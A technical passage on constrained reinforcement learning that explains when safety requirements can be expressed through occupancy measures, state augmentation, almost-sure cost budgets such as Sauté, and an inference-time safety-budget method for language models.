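Most algorithms already discount the reward. Geibel and Wysotzki note that their learning algorithm may oscillate if it discounts only the reward or only the risk, and suggest discounting the risk too. A failure at step $t$ is then weighted by $\gamma^t$, so the discounted risk never exceeds the true risk. In their test on a six-by-six grid with dangerous cells along two edges, learning with the discounted risk led to the same policy as learning with the true risk. They still used the true risk to decide how much weight the reward could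 have, which is necessary in general.

To see why, take an MDP with one state and three actions: wait, risky exit and safe exit. Both exits end the run, and taking the risky exit counts as a failure. With probability 1/2, a policy takes the risky exit at once. Otherwise it waits for one step and then takes the safe exit. It fails with probability 1/2, and its discounted occupancies are

$$q_\gamma(\text{risky})=\tfrac12,\qquad q_\gamma(\text{wait})=\tfrac12,\qquad q_\gamma(\text{safe})=\tfrac{\gamma}{2}.$$

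The safe exit has the factor $\gamma$ because it happens one step later. The three numbers sum to $(2+\gamma)/2$, and dividing by this sum gives the stationary twin:

$$\pi'(\text{risky})=\frac{1}{2+\gamma},\qquad \pi'(\text{wait})=\frac{1}{2+\gamma},\qquad \pi'(\text{safe})=\frac{\gamma}{2+\gamma}.$$

The twin waits until it takes one of the exits. The probability that this exit is the risky one is

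$$\frac{\pi'(\text{risky})}{\pi'(\text{risky})+\pi'(\text{safe})}=\frac{1}{1+\gamma}.$$

At $\gamma=0.5$, the original policy and its twin have identical discounted occupancy measures, but the original fails with probability 1/2 and the twin with probability 2/3. So no function of that measure can express a limit of, say, 0.6 on the probability of failure. Without discounting, the twin takes each action with probability 1/3 and fails with probability 1/2, the same as the original.

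A discount factor close to 1 does not solve the problem if runs are long. Suppose the policy takes the risky exit at once with probability 0.01 and otherwise waits 500 steps before exiting safely. At $\gamma=0.99$, the late safe exit has weight only $0.99^{500}\approx0.0066$. The original policy fails in 1% of runs and its twin in about 61%, yet both have a discounted risk of 0.01 and so satisfy a 1% cap on discounted risk. Worse, the usual procedure for turning an occupancy measure into a policy returns the twin.

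The discounted risk is exact if $1-\gamma$ is the real probability that the run stops after each step, for example because the task may be cancelled at any time. Both policies then have the same probability of failing before the run stops. A limit of zero also imposes the same requirement with or without discounting, because it forbids the risky exit.

### A polytope of safe policies

Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use the expressible cases to learn policies that balance several rewards. They promise "zero constraint violation" throughout learning, which sounds like a guarantee for every run. Their safety condition, however, is a set of limits on expected costs:

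$$\sum_{t,s,a}c_{j,t}(s,a)\,q_t(s,a)\le\tau_j\quad\text{for each constraint }j.$$

The costs lie between 0 and 1. Each constraint limits either the cost at one time step, known in advance, or the total cost of a run. Li and colleagues prove that the per-time-step occupancy measures of the policies that satisfy these constraints form a convex polytope, a region bounded by finitely many flat faces. Because this set is convex, the algorithm can average the occupancy measures of all the policies it has executed and derive one safe Markov policy from the result. The policy's distance from the optimum shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ learning episodes.

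"Zero violation" means that, with high probability, every policy executed during learning satisfies the limits on expected cost. A single run can still exceed those limits. With a limit of 1 on the expected total cost, the delivery policy *stick* has zero violation, although half of its shifts have a total cost of 2.

The averaging is even clearer in how the algorithm explores. It starts with a policy known to be strictly safe and, before each run, chooses at random between that policy and a new candidate. Suppose the limit is 1, the known policy has an expected cost of 0.5, and the pessimistic estimate for the candidate is 1.5. The algorithm chooses each with probability 1/2. The expected cost before the choice is at most 1, so the mixture counts as safe, but in half the runs the robot follows a candidate whose expected cost may exceed the limit.

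Requiring a strictly safe policy also rules out cost limits of zero, since no policy can have a negative expected cost. The guarantee therefore does not directly cover forbidden states, even though zero-occupancy constraints are linear. A designer who knows which transitions are possible can avoid the problem by removing the dangerous actions beforehand.

### A checklist

Three questions identify most of the requirements that are linear in the occupancy measure:

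| Question | Constraint if the answer is yes | Version of the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Does it limit the average of a sum of costs over steps, or of the cost at one step? | Expected cost at most $d$ | The one that weights the steps as the requirement does |
| Does it demand probability zero for something that a single state-action pair reveals? | Zero occupancy | Any, but per time step if the rule changes over time |
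| Does it limit the probability of an event that can happen only once per run and is visible in the step where it happens? | Expected number of occurrences at most $\delta$ | Undiscounted or per time step |

A requirement that gets three negative answers may still be expressible. For instance, a cap on the distance from a known safe policy's occupancy measure is convex but fits none of the rows. Proving that a requirement is inexpressible takes two policies with the same occupancy measure, one that meets the requirement and one that violates it.

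## Adding memory to the state

The delivery robot needs two steps to break the rule "never drive fast twice" only because its state doesn't record whether it has already driven fast. If the designer adds that fact to the state, the robot breaks the rule in a single step, by driving fast when the state records an earlier fast delivery. A zero-occupancy constraint can forbid that step. This technique, called state augmentation, makes it possible to express many other rules as well.

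### The construction

The designer chooses a memory variable $m$, a starting value for it, and an update rule

$$m_{t+1}=u(m_t,s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}),$$

which may use only the previous memory value and the latest transition. The new state is the pair $(s,m)$, and its transition probabilities are

$$\tilde P(s',m'\mid s,m,a)=\begin{cases}P(s'\mid s,a)&\text{if } m'=u(m,s,a,s'),\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

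The memory adds no randomness, so every run of the original MDP corresponds to exactly one run of the augmented MDP, and both have the same probability under a given policy.

A Markov policy on the augmented state chooses actions with probabilities $\tilde\pi(a\mid s,m)$. On the original MDP this is a history-dependent policy, because $m$ can be computed from the history by starting with the initial value and applying the update rule at each step. For the warehouse robot's repeat policy, the memory can be the robot's latest speed, with the value "none" at the start. The robot drives fast with probability 0.6 when the memory is "none", 1 when it is "fast" and 0 when it is "slow", so the policy depends only on the augmented state.

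*Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes* (Dimitrova, Finkbeiner and Torfah, 2020) defines a finite-memory policy in the same way, as a machine with an update function and a rule that gives action probabilities for each pair of memory and state. Under such a policy, these pairs form a Markov chain. If the MDP is finite, so is this chain, even though the number of possible histories is infinite.

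Depending on the requirement, the memory can hold the remaining budget, the total cost so far, or the state of an automaton that tracks a rule about the order of events. In *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023) need only one bit, which records whether the run has been safe so far. They note that adding this bit amounts to building a product MDP with an automaton.

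### Expected values become linear

Let $f$ assign a number to every $T$-step trajectory, such as 1 if the total cost exceeds a budget and 0 otherwise. If $f$ can be computed from the final state and memory, so that $f(\text{trajectory})=F(s_T,m_T)$ for some function $F$, then its expected value is linear in the augmented MDP's per-time-step occupancy measure, $\tilde q_t(s,m,a)$.

1. A policy produces the same distribution over trajectories in both MDPs, so $\mathbb{E}[f]$ is the same number in both.
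2. Only the final state and memory matter, so $\mathbb{E}[f]=\sum_{s',m'}F(s',m')\Pr(S_T=s',M_T=m')$.
3. The last transition produces the final pair, so $\Pr(S_T=s',M_T=m')=\sum_{s,m,a}\tilde P(s',m'\mid s,m,a)\,\tilde q_{T-1}(s,m,a)$.

Neither $F$ nor $\tilde P$ depends on the policy, so $\mathbb{E}[f]$ is a weighted sum of occupancies with fixed weights. The augmented model is also an MDP, so its occupancies satisfy the usual flow equations, and the constraint $\mathbb{E}[f]\le\delta$ can be added to the usual linear program. If runs end at random times, the designer can count $F$ in the step that ends the run and use the undiscounted augmented occupancy measure.

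The theorem about memoryless twins also holds for the augmented state, so policies that remember more than $m$ achieve no additional augmented occupancy measures. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, apply this with the total reward so far as the memory. The augmented occupancy measures of all randomised history-dependent policies form a polyhedron, and policies that use only the time step, the state and the running total can achieve every point in it. If the augmented state is enough to calculate the constraints and the objective, it is therefore also enough for an optimal policy.

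Mannor and Tsitsiklis give an example in which deterministic policies do better by remembering more than the running total. Each run passes through one of two states, neither of which affects anything later. A policy that remembers which state it visited can use that in place of a coin toss when choosing later actions.

For runs of fixed length, some memory always suffices, because the robot can remember the whole run. Usually it needs to remember much less. Ten deliveries have 1,024 possible sequences of speeds but only 11 possible total costs. The size of the memory depends on how many values it can take, not on how many variables it contains. Subramani and colleagues show that one can choose the rewards and the discount factor so that no two trajectories have the same return. The return then identifies the whole run with a single number, but that number needs as many possible values as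 there are trajectories.

### The two deliveries with a running total

For the robot with two deliveries, let the memory be the cost so far. It is 0 before the first delivery, so the first step looks the same as before. The augmented occupancies for the second delivery are:

| Cost so far and action | Independent | Switch | Stick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, fast | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0, slow | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
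| 1, fast | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, slow | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |

The two "fast" entries differ between policies, but they always sum to 1/2, and the original occupancy measure records only this sum. The total cost exceeds 1 exactly when the robot drives fast after already incurring a cost of 1. The probability $p$ of this, which the original measure leaves out, is the entry in the third row: 1/4, 0 and 1/2 for the three policies.

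The linear program can now solve the problem in which every Markov policy failed in half the shifts. In that problem, an urgent or fragile order determines the speed of the first delivery, and each shift needs exactly one fast delivery. The deadline forces the entry for "0, slow" to be zero, and the risk limit does the same for "1, fast". Each value of the running total has probability 1/2, so "0, fast" and "1, slow" each have occupancy 1/2. Dividing these occupancies by the probability of each running total gives the policy that always makes the second delivery at the opposite speed from the first and never fails.

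Mannor and Tsitsiklis use a similar problem to show how this memory can increase the reward. A decision maker can stop at once with a reward of 0 or take a gamble that gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability. After gambling, the decision maker chooses a second reward of either 0 or 1. The total must have zero variance. A decision maker who doesn't know the running total can meet this requirement only by stopping at once, for a total of 0. One who knows it can gamble and then choose the second reward that brings the total to 1 every time.

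### Nonlinear requirements stay nonlinear

The probability of overspending is linear in the distribution over trajectories, because each trajectory contributes its probability multiplied by 1 if it overspends and 0 if it doesn't. The only reason it can't be expressed as a function of the original occupancy measure is that it isn't a sum of separate contributions from each step. Variance and CVaR have the further problem of being nonlinear in the distribution over trajectories.

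The *stick* policy tosses a coin to choose between always going fast and always going slow, so a linear quantity's value under *stick* must be the average of its values under those two policies.

| | Always fast | Always slow | Average | Stick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the total cost exceeds 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Variance of the total cost | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean total cost over the worst half of runs (CVaR) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

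Whatever the robot remembers, the augmented occupancy measure of the mixture is the average of the two policies' measures. A linear function of it would therefore give *stick* a variance of 0 and a CVaR of 1, and both are wrong.

Subramani and colleagues explain that preferences between lotteries over finitely many trajectories amount to maximising the expected value of some function of the trajectory if and only if they satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms from economics. A designer who ranks policies by their variance violates the independence axiom. Such a designer is indifferent between always going fast and always going slow, but prefers either to a coin toss between them.

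Augmentation does help with variance, because it makes variance a function of the occupancy measure. Both terms can now be calculated from the distribution of the final running total:

$$\operatorname{Var}(C)=\mathbb{E}[C^2]-(\mathbb{E}[C])^2.$$

The expectations $\mathbb{E}[C]$ and $\mathbb{E}[C^2]$ are each linear in the augmented occupancies, but the variance is not, because it subtracts the square of the mean. Mannor and Tsitsiklis show that the achievable pairs of $\mathbb{E}[C]$ and $\mathbb{E}[C^2]$ form a polyhedron, while the set of achievable pairs of mean and variance need not be convex.

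Memory also lets dynamic programming handle more nonlinear objectives. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adds a "stock", a generalised running total, to the state. Dynamic programming can then optimise some functions of the return's distribution that it otherwise could not.

### What the robot could have done

Adding a memory variable does not capture requirements about what could have happened in a run, because the variable records only what did happen. Skalse and Abate call these requirements modal tasks, and one of their examples is always being able to return to the start state. Suppose a robot drives down a ramp and works on the lower floor until its shift ends. Its trajectory is the same whether or not it could have driven back up. Memory of that trajectory therefore cannot determine whether the robot met the requirement, which depends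 on the transition probabilities of actions it never took.

A designer who knows those probabilities can avoid the difficulty by working out which states allow a return and requiring zero occupancy for all the others. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for rewards. In any one environment, some ordinary reward function ranks policies exactly as the modal task does, but no single reward function does so in every environment unless the task's dependence on the dynamics makes no difference to the ranking. They give such environment-specific rewards little weight, as they did for risk. They also argue that modal tasks matter because a simulator may underestimate a risk, so a robot that avoids every state from which it could quickly get into danger is likely to be safer in the real world than one that avoids only the danger itself.

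The ability to return can also be a matter of degree. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) consider a robot that explores until its operator recalls it, which happens with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step. When recalled, it must be able to get home with probability at least $\delta$. Let $v(s)$ be the highest achievable probability of getting home from state $s$. With known dynamics, the requirement becomes

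$$\sum_{s,a}(1-\gamma)\,v(s)\,q_\gamma(s,a)\ge\delta.$$

The robot's probability of getting home, averaged over discounted time, is linear in the ordinary discounted occupancy measure and needs no added memory. For example, suppose the robot spends 20% of its discounted time on the lower floor, can get home from there with probability 0.5, and can always get home from anywhere else. Its average probability of getting home is then $0.2\cdot0.5+0.8\cdot1=0.9$.

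Uncertain dynamics make the problem much harder. One of Moldovan and Abbeel's examples has two equally likely maps. Each map has a route home, but the routes differ, so a robot that does not know which map is correct may take the wrong one. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore require a single return policy that is good enough on average over the possible maps. Deciding whether any exploration policy meets this requirement is NP-hard, so an efficient general algorithm is unlikely to exist.

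### Comparing several runs

Other requirements compare runs with one another. Clarkson and Schneider (2009) named these requirements in *Hyperproperties*. A trace property is a set of acceptable runs, so one can check it run by run. A hyperproperty is a set of trace properties and applies to all of a system's possible runs together.

The standard example is secure information flow. Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour (2018), in *HyperPCTL*, consider a program with a secret variable and a public one. Probabilistic noninterference requires the public variable to take each value with the same probability, whatever the secret's initial value. Suppose a robot carries either medicine or ordinary parcels, and onlookers should not be able to infer the cargo from the robot's speed. A single run in which medicine travels fast doesn't show whether there is a leak, because the speed reveals the cargo if parcels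 always travel slowly but not if they travel fast just as often. The robot cannot determine whether there is a leak by remembering its current run, since the answer depends on what happens in other runs.

The requirement can still be linear. If the starting state records the cargo and both kinds are equally likely, the speed of the first step reveals nothing exactly when

$$q_0(\text{medicine},\text{fast})=q_0(\text{parcels},\text{fast}).$$

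In *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs*, Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues (2026) study this kind of comparison between event probabilities. They expand the state to record which targets a run has reached, which turns the comparison into a limit on a difference between expected rewards.

One of their examples is von Neumann's method for getting a fair result from a biased coin: flip it twice, return the first result if the two differ, and otherwise start again. Gerlach and colleagues let the coin's bias vary between 0.59 and 0.61 from flip to flip, in any way that depends on the past. The two results are then no longer exactly equally likely, but their probabilities always differ by less than 0.1. (The largest possible difference is about 0.04.)

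Requirements on pairs of runs can remain nonlinear however much the robot remembers about a single run. Suppose a thief who has watched one shift should not be able to count on seeing the same speeds in the next. The probability that two independent shifts match is $\sum_\tau\Pr(\tau)^2$, where $\tau$ ranges over the possible sequences of speeds. It is 1/4 for *independent* and 1/2 for both *switch* and *stick*. The squares make it nonlinear in the distribution over trajectories. An upper limit on this probability is still a convex constraint on that distribution, but a lower limit, which staff might want so that the robot is predictable, is not.

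The designer could run two copies of the MDP side by side, a technique called self-composition. "Both shifts match" is then an ordinary event in one combined MDP. However, a policy for the combined MDP can let each copy react to the other, which separate shifts cannot do. Dimitrova and colleagues use self-composition for verification, because a requirement that holds for every policy of the combined MDP also holds for every pair of separate policies. The converse can fail, and they prove that no algorithm can decide every requirement in their logic.

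*HypRL* (Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2025) learns a separate policy for each run in the comparison. In one test, a firefighting robot and a medical robot move through a burning three-by-three grid. They must stay within two cells of each other, and the medical robot must not enter a burning cell until the firefighting robot has put out the fire. The algorithm looks for policies that maximise the probability that the two runs together satisfy all the rules. A designer who controls both robots and lets them share information can more simply put both positions and the state of the fires into one MDP. Each trajectory then contains the moves of both robots, so the rules no longer compare separate runs.

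## Cost limits that must hold on every trajectory

An expected-cost limit of 1 accepts both of the delivery policies *switch* and *stick*, although *stick* costs 2 in half of its shifts. A designer who wants to exclude *stick* can set an almost-sure budget, which limits the total cost of each run:

$$\Pr\Big(\sum_t\gamma^t c(S_t,A_t)\le d\Big)=1.$$

The budget implies the expected-cost constraint, but the constraint does not imply the budget, because low-cost trajectories can offset high-cost ones in the average. Like a ban on forbidden states, the budget requires an event to have probability zero, but that event, exceeding the budget, cannot be identified from any single state-action pair.

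### A one-way test

When costs are nonnegative, the occupancy measure still gives a sufficient condition: if the memoryless twin meets the budget on all runs, so does the original policy. Suppose the original policy overspends with positive probability. The total cost then passes $d$ after finitely many steps, so some finite trajectory with positive probability is already over budget. The twin can follow every trajectory possible under the original policy, so it can overspend too.

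The converse fails, since *switch* meets a budget of 1 and its twin *independent* does not.

Searching only for Markov policies that meet the budget is therefore safe but can miss better policies. In the version of the delivery problem where an urgent or fragile order determines the first speed, suppose the robot should drive fast as often as a budget of 1 allows. A Markov policy can't tell whether the first delivery was fast, so it must always make the second one slowly, and it averages half a fast delivery per shift. A robot that remembers its first speed can make exactly one fast delivery in every shift.

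### Tracking the remaining budget

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) turns the problem with an almost-sure budget into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem by adding the remaining budget to the state. "Sauté" comes from "safety augmented".

1. Replace the single limit by one for each time step. With nonnegative costs the running total never falls, so the final total is within the budget exactly when every partial total is.
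2. Add a variable $z$ that starts at $z_0=d$ and follows $z_{t+1}=(z_t-c(s_t,a_t))/\gamma$. The division by $\gamma$ expresses the remaining budget in the value of current costs. Without it, the update would also need the time step.
3. Change the objective. Let $k(s,a)$ be the task cost that the robot should minimise, such as time. The new task cost is $k(s,a)$ while $z\ge0$ and infinite once $z<0$.

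For example, let $d=1.5$ and $\gamma=0.9$, and suppose a robot makes many deliveries and drives fast on the first. The remaining budget is then $0.5/0.9\approx0.56$, too little for another fast delivery. If the robot drives slowly from then on, $z$ grows by a factor of $1/0.9$ each time and reaches 1.05 at step 7, which is enough for a second fast delivery. This growth is reasonable if later harm counts for less, but not if the budget represents battery charge, which doesn't increase while the robot waits. Sootla and colleagues set the safety discount factor of Sauté to 1 in their experiments, which removes the effect.

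In a finite MDP with finitely many possible values of $z$, the budget is now a zero-occupancy constraint on augmented states with $z<0$. A linear program can enforce this constraint exactly. Because the constraint only removes actions, some deterministic policy is optimal, whereas expected-cost constraints often require randomisation.

Sootla and colleagues prove two results for continuous states and actions. In the first, they replace the infinite cost with a finite penalty $n$. They assume that the task costs are bounded, nonnegative and lower semicontinuous, that the action set is compact, and that the transition probabilities vary continuously in a weak sense. Under these assumptions, the Bellman equation holds and there is an optimal policy that depends only on $s$ and $z$. As $n$ grows, the optimal values rise towards the optimal value for the infinite penalty.

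The second result is that if an optimal policy under the infinite penalty has finite expected cost, it meets the budget with probability one and is optimal among the policies that do. This is because any positive probability of overspending would make the expected cost infinite. The theorem assumes that the budget is achievable, so it does not apply when every policy sometimes overspends.

Learning algorithms need a finite penalty $n$, so the optimal policy may still exceed the cost limit. Suppose a shortcut saves one unit of task cost and leads to a single penalty of 200 with probability 0.001. The expected penalty is 0.2, so the optimal policy takes the shortcut. In a finite MDP with runs of fixed length, a finite penalty is enough to prevent overspending if it exceeds the largest possible task cost of a run divided by the probability of the rarest possible run. This threshold can be enormous.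 When Sootla and colleagues varied $n$ on a double pendulum, raising it from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs with unusually high safety costs, but values of 10,000 and 100,000 produced more of them, which they attribute to numerical problems.

### What Sauté achieved in experiments

Sauté changes the environment rather than the learning algorithm, so Sootla and colleagues could combine it with several standard algorithms. In the main tests, they trained each method with five random seeds and evaluated each policy on 100 runs. On a pendulum swing-up task with a budget of 30, the Sauté versions of three algorithms (PPO, TRPO and SAC) stayed within the budget on all evaluated runs, while methods with expected-cost constraints exceeded it on some. Even 500 runs without a violation are compatible with a violation probability of about 0.6%, so the test can't establish safety with probability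 one.

They also recorded costs during training on two harder tasks. In Reacher, a robot arm has to avoid an unsafe region, and in Point Goal, a simulated robot has to get around a hazard to reach its goal.

| Safety cost per run | Reacher, budget 10: mean | Reacher: 99th percentile | Point Goal, budget 20: mean | Point Goal: 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sauté TRPO | 4.51 | 9.12 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
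| TRPO with an adjustable penalty | 6.44 | 14.85 | 19.21 | 55.05 |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 9.95 | 13.18 | 17.92 | 58.04 |
| TRPO with a CVaR constraint | 7.81 | 17.41 | 0.93 | 33.02 |

All four methods had mean costs below the budget, but only Sauté's 99th percentiles were below it too. Its average return on Point Goal was slightly lower, 2.77 compared with 2.90 to 2.96 for the other three. Sauté also had rare high-cost runs on Point Goal. If at least 99% of runs had zero cost and the mean was 0.19, the rest must have had an average cost of at least 19. Sootla and colleagues do report a few violations on this task.

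The benefit of including the memory $z$ in the state depended on the task. On the double pendulum, removing $z$ while keeping the penalty made the policy too cautious, so it left much of the budget unused and performed worse on the task. On the swing-up task, removing $z$ did little harm because all test runs started from nearly the same position. At any given time, the remaining budget was similar across runs, so the policy didn't need to observe it.

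Because the budget is the starting value of $z$, one policy can also work for several budgets. Policies trained with a budget of 60 performed about as well at 40 and 80 as policies trained for those budgets, apart from some violations. Training with random budgets between 5 and 100 improved compliance.

### Raising the budget during training

Sauté's guarantee applies to the optimal policy, so the robot may exceed its safety budget while it is still learning. A follow-up paper, *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022), introduces Simmer, a method that starts with a strict budget and raises it towards the target. Simmer is based on the paper's observation that lower budgets usually lead to smaller bursts of safety costs early in training.

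One version uses a PI controller, which compares the observed cost with a planned schedule after each round of training and changes the budget in proportion to the current error and the sum of recent errors. The other version learns when to lower, keep or raise the budget. It gets the largest reward for raising the budget when costs are well below it, and for lowering the budget when costs are well above it. On the pendulum, both versions reduced the number of runs that violated the constraint compared with Sauté on a fixed budget. The PI version did better, but it needs a schedule in advance. Neither prevented an initial burst of violations, and Sootla and colleagues give no provable guarantee of safety during training.

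They also argue that the remaining budget belongs in the state when the constraint is only on expected cost, but such a constraint never requires memory, because every policy has a memoryless counterpart with the same expected reward and cost. Their example is a robot with two safe paths through a hazardous area. The paths cross, and switching from one to the other at the crossing exceeds the budget. The robot would need to know how it reached the crossing only if it had to stay within the budget on every run.

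Adding $z$ did make training more stable in Sootla and colleagues' expected-cost experiments. Since memory does not improve the best achievable result, the benefit probably comes from easier learning. They point out that without $z$ the algorithm gets information about a violation only after the run, whereas $z$ shows throughout the run how close the robot is to one.

### Why per-step limits do not remove the need for memory

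According to the survey by Wachi and colleagues, every problem with an almost-sure budget can be transformed into one with an almost-sure limit on the cost of each step, which seems to make this memory unnecessary. Per-step limits fixed in advance are zero-occupancy constraints, so a transformation into such limits would make budgets expressible in the per-time-step occupancy measure.

The proof defines the remaining budget

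$$\eta_t=\gamma^{-t}\Big(d-\sum_{i<t}\gamma^i c(s_i,a_i)\Big)$$

and observes that a run stays within the total budget exactly when $c(s_t,a_t)\le\eta_t$ at every step. This is correct, but $\eta_t$ is Sauté's variable $z_t$. It depends on what the robot has already spent, while the survey's definition of the per-step problem has fixed numbers as limits.

Fixed limits on the cost of each step are not enough, even for policies without memory. With a budget of 1 for two deliveries, "fast, then slow" and "slow, then fast" are both acceptable. To accept both, the limits must allow a cost of 1 at each step, but then they also accept "fast, then fast", which exceeds the budget. The transformation therefore works only if the limits may depend on the history. A robot must track $\eta_t$ to obey such limits, so the transformation already includes the state augmentation.

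Even when $\eta_t$ is known, checking one step at a time isn't enough to enforce the limit. Suppose the robot has one unit left and the only way out of a room uses one unit. A fast step inside the room passes the check, but the robot then can't leave without exceeding the limit. A planner has to rule out the fast step in advance, as Sauté's infinite penalty does through the Bellman equation.

### Budgets for the answers of language models

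*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) applies Sauté to text generation. Its method, InferenceGuard, steers a language model's choice of words without changing the model's weights. The state is the prompt and the answer so far, and each action adds one token (a word or part of a word). A separate cost model scores the harmfulness of partial answers, and the scores count against a budget of 10 per answer. The task cost is the negative of a helpfulness score for the complete answer.

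In this MDP the augmentation adds no information, because the state already contains every token needed to compute the remaining budget. Each state also has only one possible history, so the ordinary occupancy measure determines the whole distribution over answers. The explicit budget is still useful because InferenceGuard's critic, a small network that predicts the outcome of unfinished answers, takes the language model's internal representations as input instead of the text.

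Ji and colleagues prove that an optimal policy for the internal representations is also optimal for the text if the representations preserve all costs and transition probabilities. They also assume bounded, nonnegative task costs and continuity conditions like those for Sauté. Their safety theorem is the same as Sauté's, that an optimal policy with finite expected cost under the infinite penalty is safe with probability one. The theorem also requires nonnegative safety costs. The cost model gives many complete answers negative scores, so whether the experiments meet this condition depends on how the scores accumulate.

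The practical algorithm is a search that is not guaranteed to find the optimal policy. It generates 128 candidate continuations of 32 tokens, keeps the best quarter and repeats. It heavily penalizes candidates that are over budget or that the critic predicts will go over. Ji and colleagues tested it on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, with the seven-billion-parameter models Alpaca, which had no safety training, and Beaver, which did.

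| | Alpaca: mean cost score | Alpaca: answers within budget | Beaver: mean cost score | Beaver: answers within budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 1.33 | 29.47% | −2.89 | 75.89% |
| Search with a fixed penalty on cost | −1.28 | 52.43% | −4.21 | 87.35% |
| Search with the remaining budget | 0.55 | 61.79% | −2.94 | 97.36% |
| InferenceGuard with critic | −1.01 | 91.04% | −2.94 | 100% |

Search with a fixed penalty gave the lowest mean cost score on both models, but it left more answers over budget than either method that tracks the budget, so here too, reducing average harm is a different goal from reducing violations.

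With Alpaca, about 9% of InferenceGuard's answers still exceeded the budget, so the theorem's guarantee does not hold for the algorithm. The 100% for Beaver was measured on test prompts with the same cost model that steered the search, so it doesn't show that people would consider every answer safe. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, to future work. Generating an answer with Alpaca also took 71 seconds instead of 1.1.

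### Long-run averages on each run

If a robot works indefinitely and costs aren't discounted, a finite total budget may be impossible to meet. A designer can limit the long-run average cost of each run instead:

$$\Pr\Big(\limsup_{N\to\infty}\frac1N\sum_{t<N}c(S_t,A_t)\le d\Big)=1.$$

This sample-path constraint is sometimes equivalent to a limit on the expected average cost. Under a stationary policy, the states of a finite MDP form a Markov chain. A recurrent class is a set of states that a run never leaves once it enters, and in which it keeps returning to every state. If the chain has only one recurrent class, then by the law of large numbers for Markov chains, every run has the same long-run average cost with probability one. That average equals the expected average, which is linear in the long-run visit frequencies.

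With two classes, a policy can meet a limit on expected average cost but exceed it on some runs. Suppose a robot chooses between two halls at the start and can never change. Work in hall A earns more reward but has a cost of 2 per step, and work in hall B has no cost. If the robot chooses each hall with probability 1/2, its expected average cost is 1, but each run averages either 2 or 0. This policy meets a limit of 1 on the expected average, but if the limit applies to every run, the robot must choose hall B.

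*On reachability of Markov chains* (2018) uses the term "multichain" for models in which some stationary policy has at least two recurrent classes. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011) cites two papers by Ross and Varadarajan on sample-path constraints. The 1989 paper covers communicating MDPs, in which some policy can get from any state to any other. The 1991 paper uses a decomposition approach.

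Now suppose the halls communicate through a corridor that takes one step to cross, at no cost. At each step in a hall, the robot leaves with a small probability $\varepsilon$. This stationary policy has a single recurrent class and divides the robot's time equally between the halls, so every run has an average cost of $1/(1+\varepsilon)$, just under the limit. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the robot spends less time in the corridor and earns almost as much as the expected-average constraint would allow. At $\varepsilon=0$, however, the robot never changes halls, and the halls are again separate recurrent classes. Communication therefore lets stationary policies come arbitrarily close to the best result, but not reach it.

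If parts of an MDP are not connected, a run can settle in any of several parts, and its average cost has to meet the limit in whichever part it settles. One can divide the MDP into parts within which the robot can circulate indefinitely, find the best policy for each, and then steer the robot only towards parts where the limit can be met.

Memory can separate the two constraints even when there is only one state. Suppose the delivery robot works forever, tosses a coin once, and then makes every delivery fast or every delivery slowly. Each run has an average cost of 1 or 0. A robot that tosses a new coin before each delivery is its memoryless twin, with the same per-time-step occupancy measure but an average cost of 1/2 on every run. If the limit is 0.6, the twin always complies, while the policy with memory fails half the time. With total budgets, the twin can never be safer than the original.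 The difference arises because a long-run average doesn't depend on any finite part of a run, so the twin's ability to reproduce every finite trajectory doesn't determine its average cost.

### Utilities of each run's own frequencies

A related problem arises when the objective is a nonlinear function $F$ of how often a run visits each state. Convex reinforcement learning usually applies $F$ to the expected visit frequencies, which are a normalised occupancy measure. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a real robot may get only one run. If $D$ is that run's visit frequencies, the relevant quantity is $\mathbb{E}[F(D)]$ rather than the usual $F(\mathbb{E}[D])$. The two are equal when $F$ is linear but generally differ otherwise.

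Suppose the delivery robot should vary its speed within each shift, and $F$ is the entropy of the frequencies of fast and slow deliveries. The entropy is $\ln2\approx0.69$ if a shift has one fast and one slow delivery, and 0 if both have the same speed. The usual objective applies $F$ to the expected frequencies, which are one half each under all three policies, so it gives every policy 0.69 and can't distinguish them. But the average entropy of a single shift is 0.69 for *switch*, 0.35 for *independent* and 0 for *stick*.

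Mutti and colleagues bound the loss from optimising the usual objective when performance depends on the combined frequencies of $n$ runs. For $S$ states, runs of $T$ steps and a function $F$ that changes at most $L$ times as fast as its input, the loss is at most

$$4LT\sqrt{\frac{2S\ln(4T/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Halving the bound takes four times as many runs. With a single run the bound is weak, so they also computed optimal policies for small MDPs. In an exploration task with three states and six steps, the best single-run policy always visited the states equally often. It was deterministic and used memory to choose states it had not visited enough. The policy that was optimal for the expected frequencies chose at random and produced uneven visits on some runs.

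To find the best single-run policy, Mutti and colleagues treat the whole history as the state and give the reward $F(D)$ at the end of the run. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the run's length. Since $F$ depends only on visit frequencies, we can replace the history with the current state and a count of visits to each state, which usually have far fewer possible combinations than there are histories.

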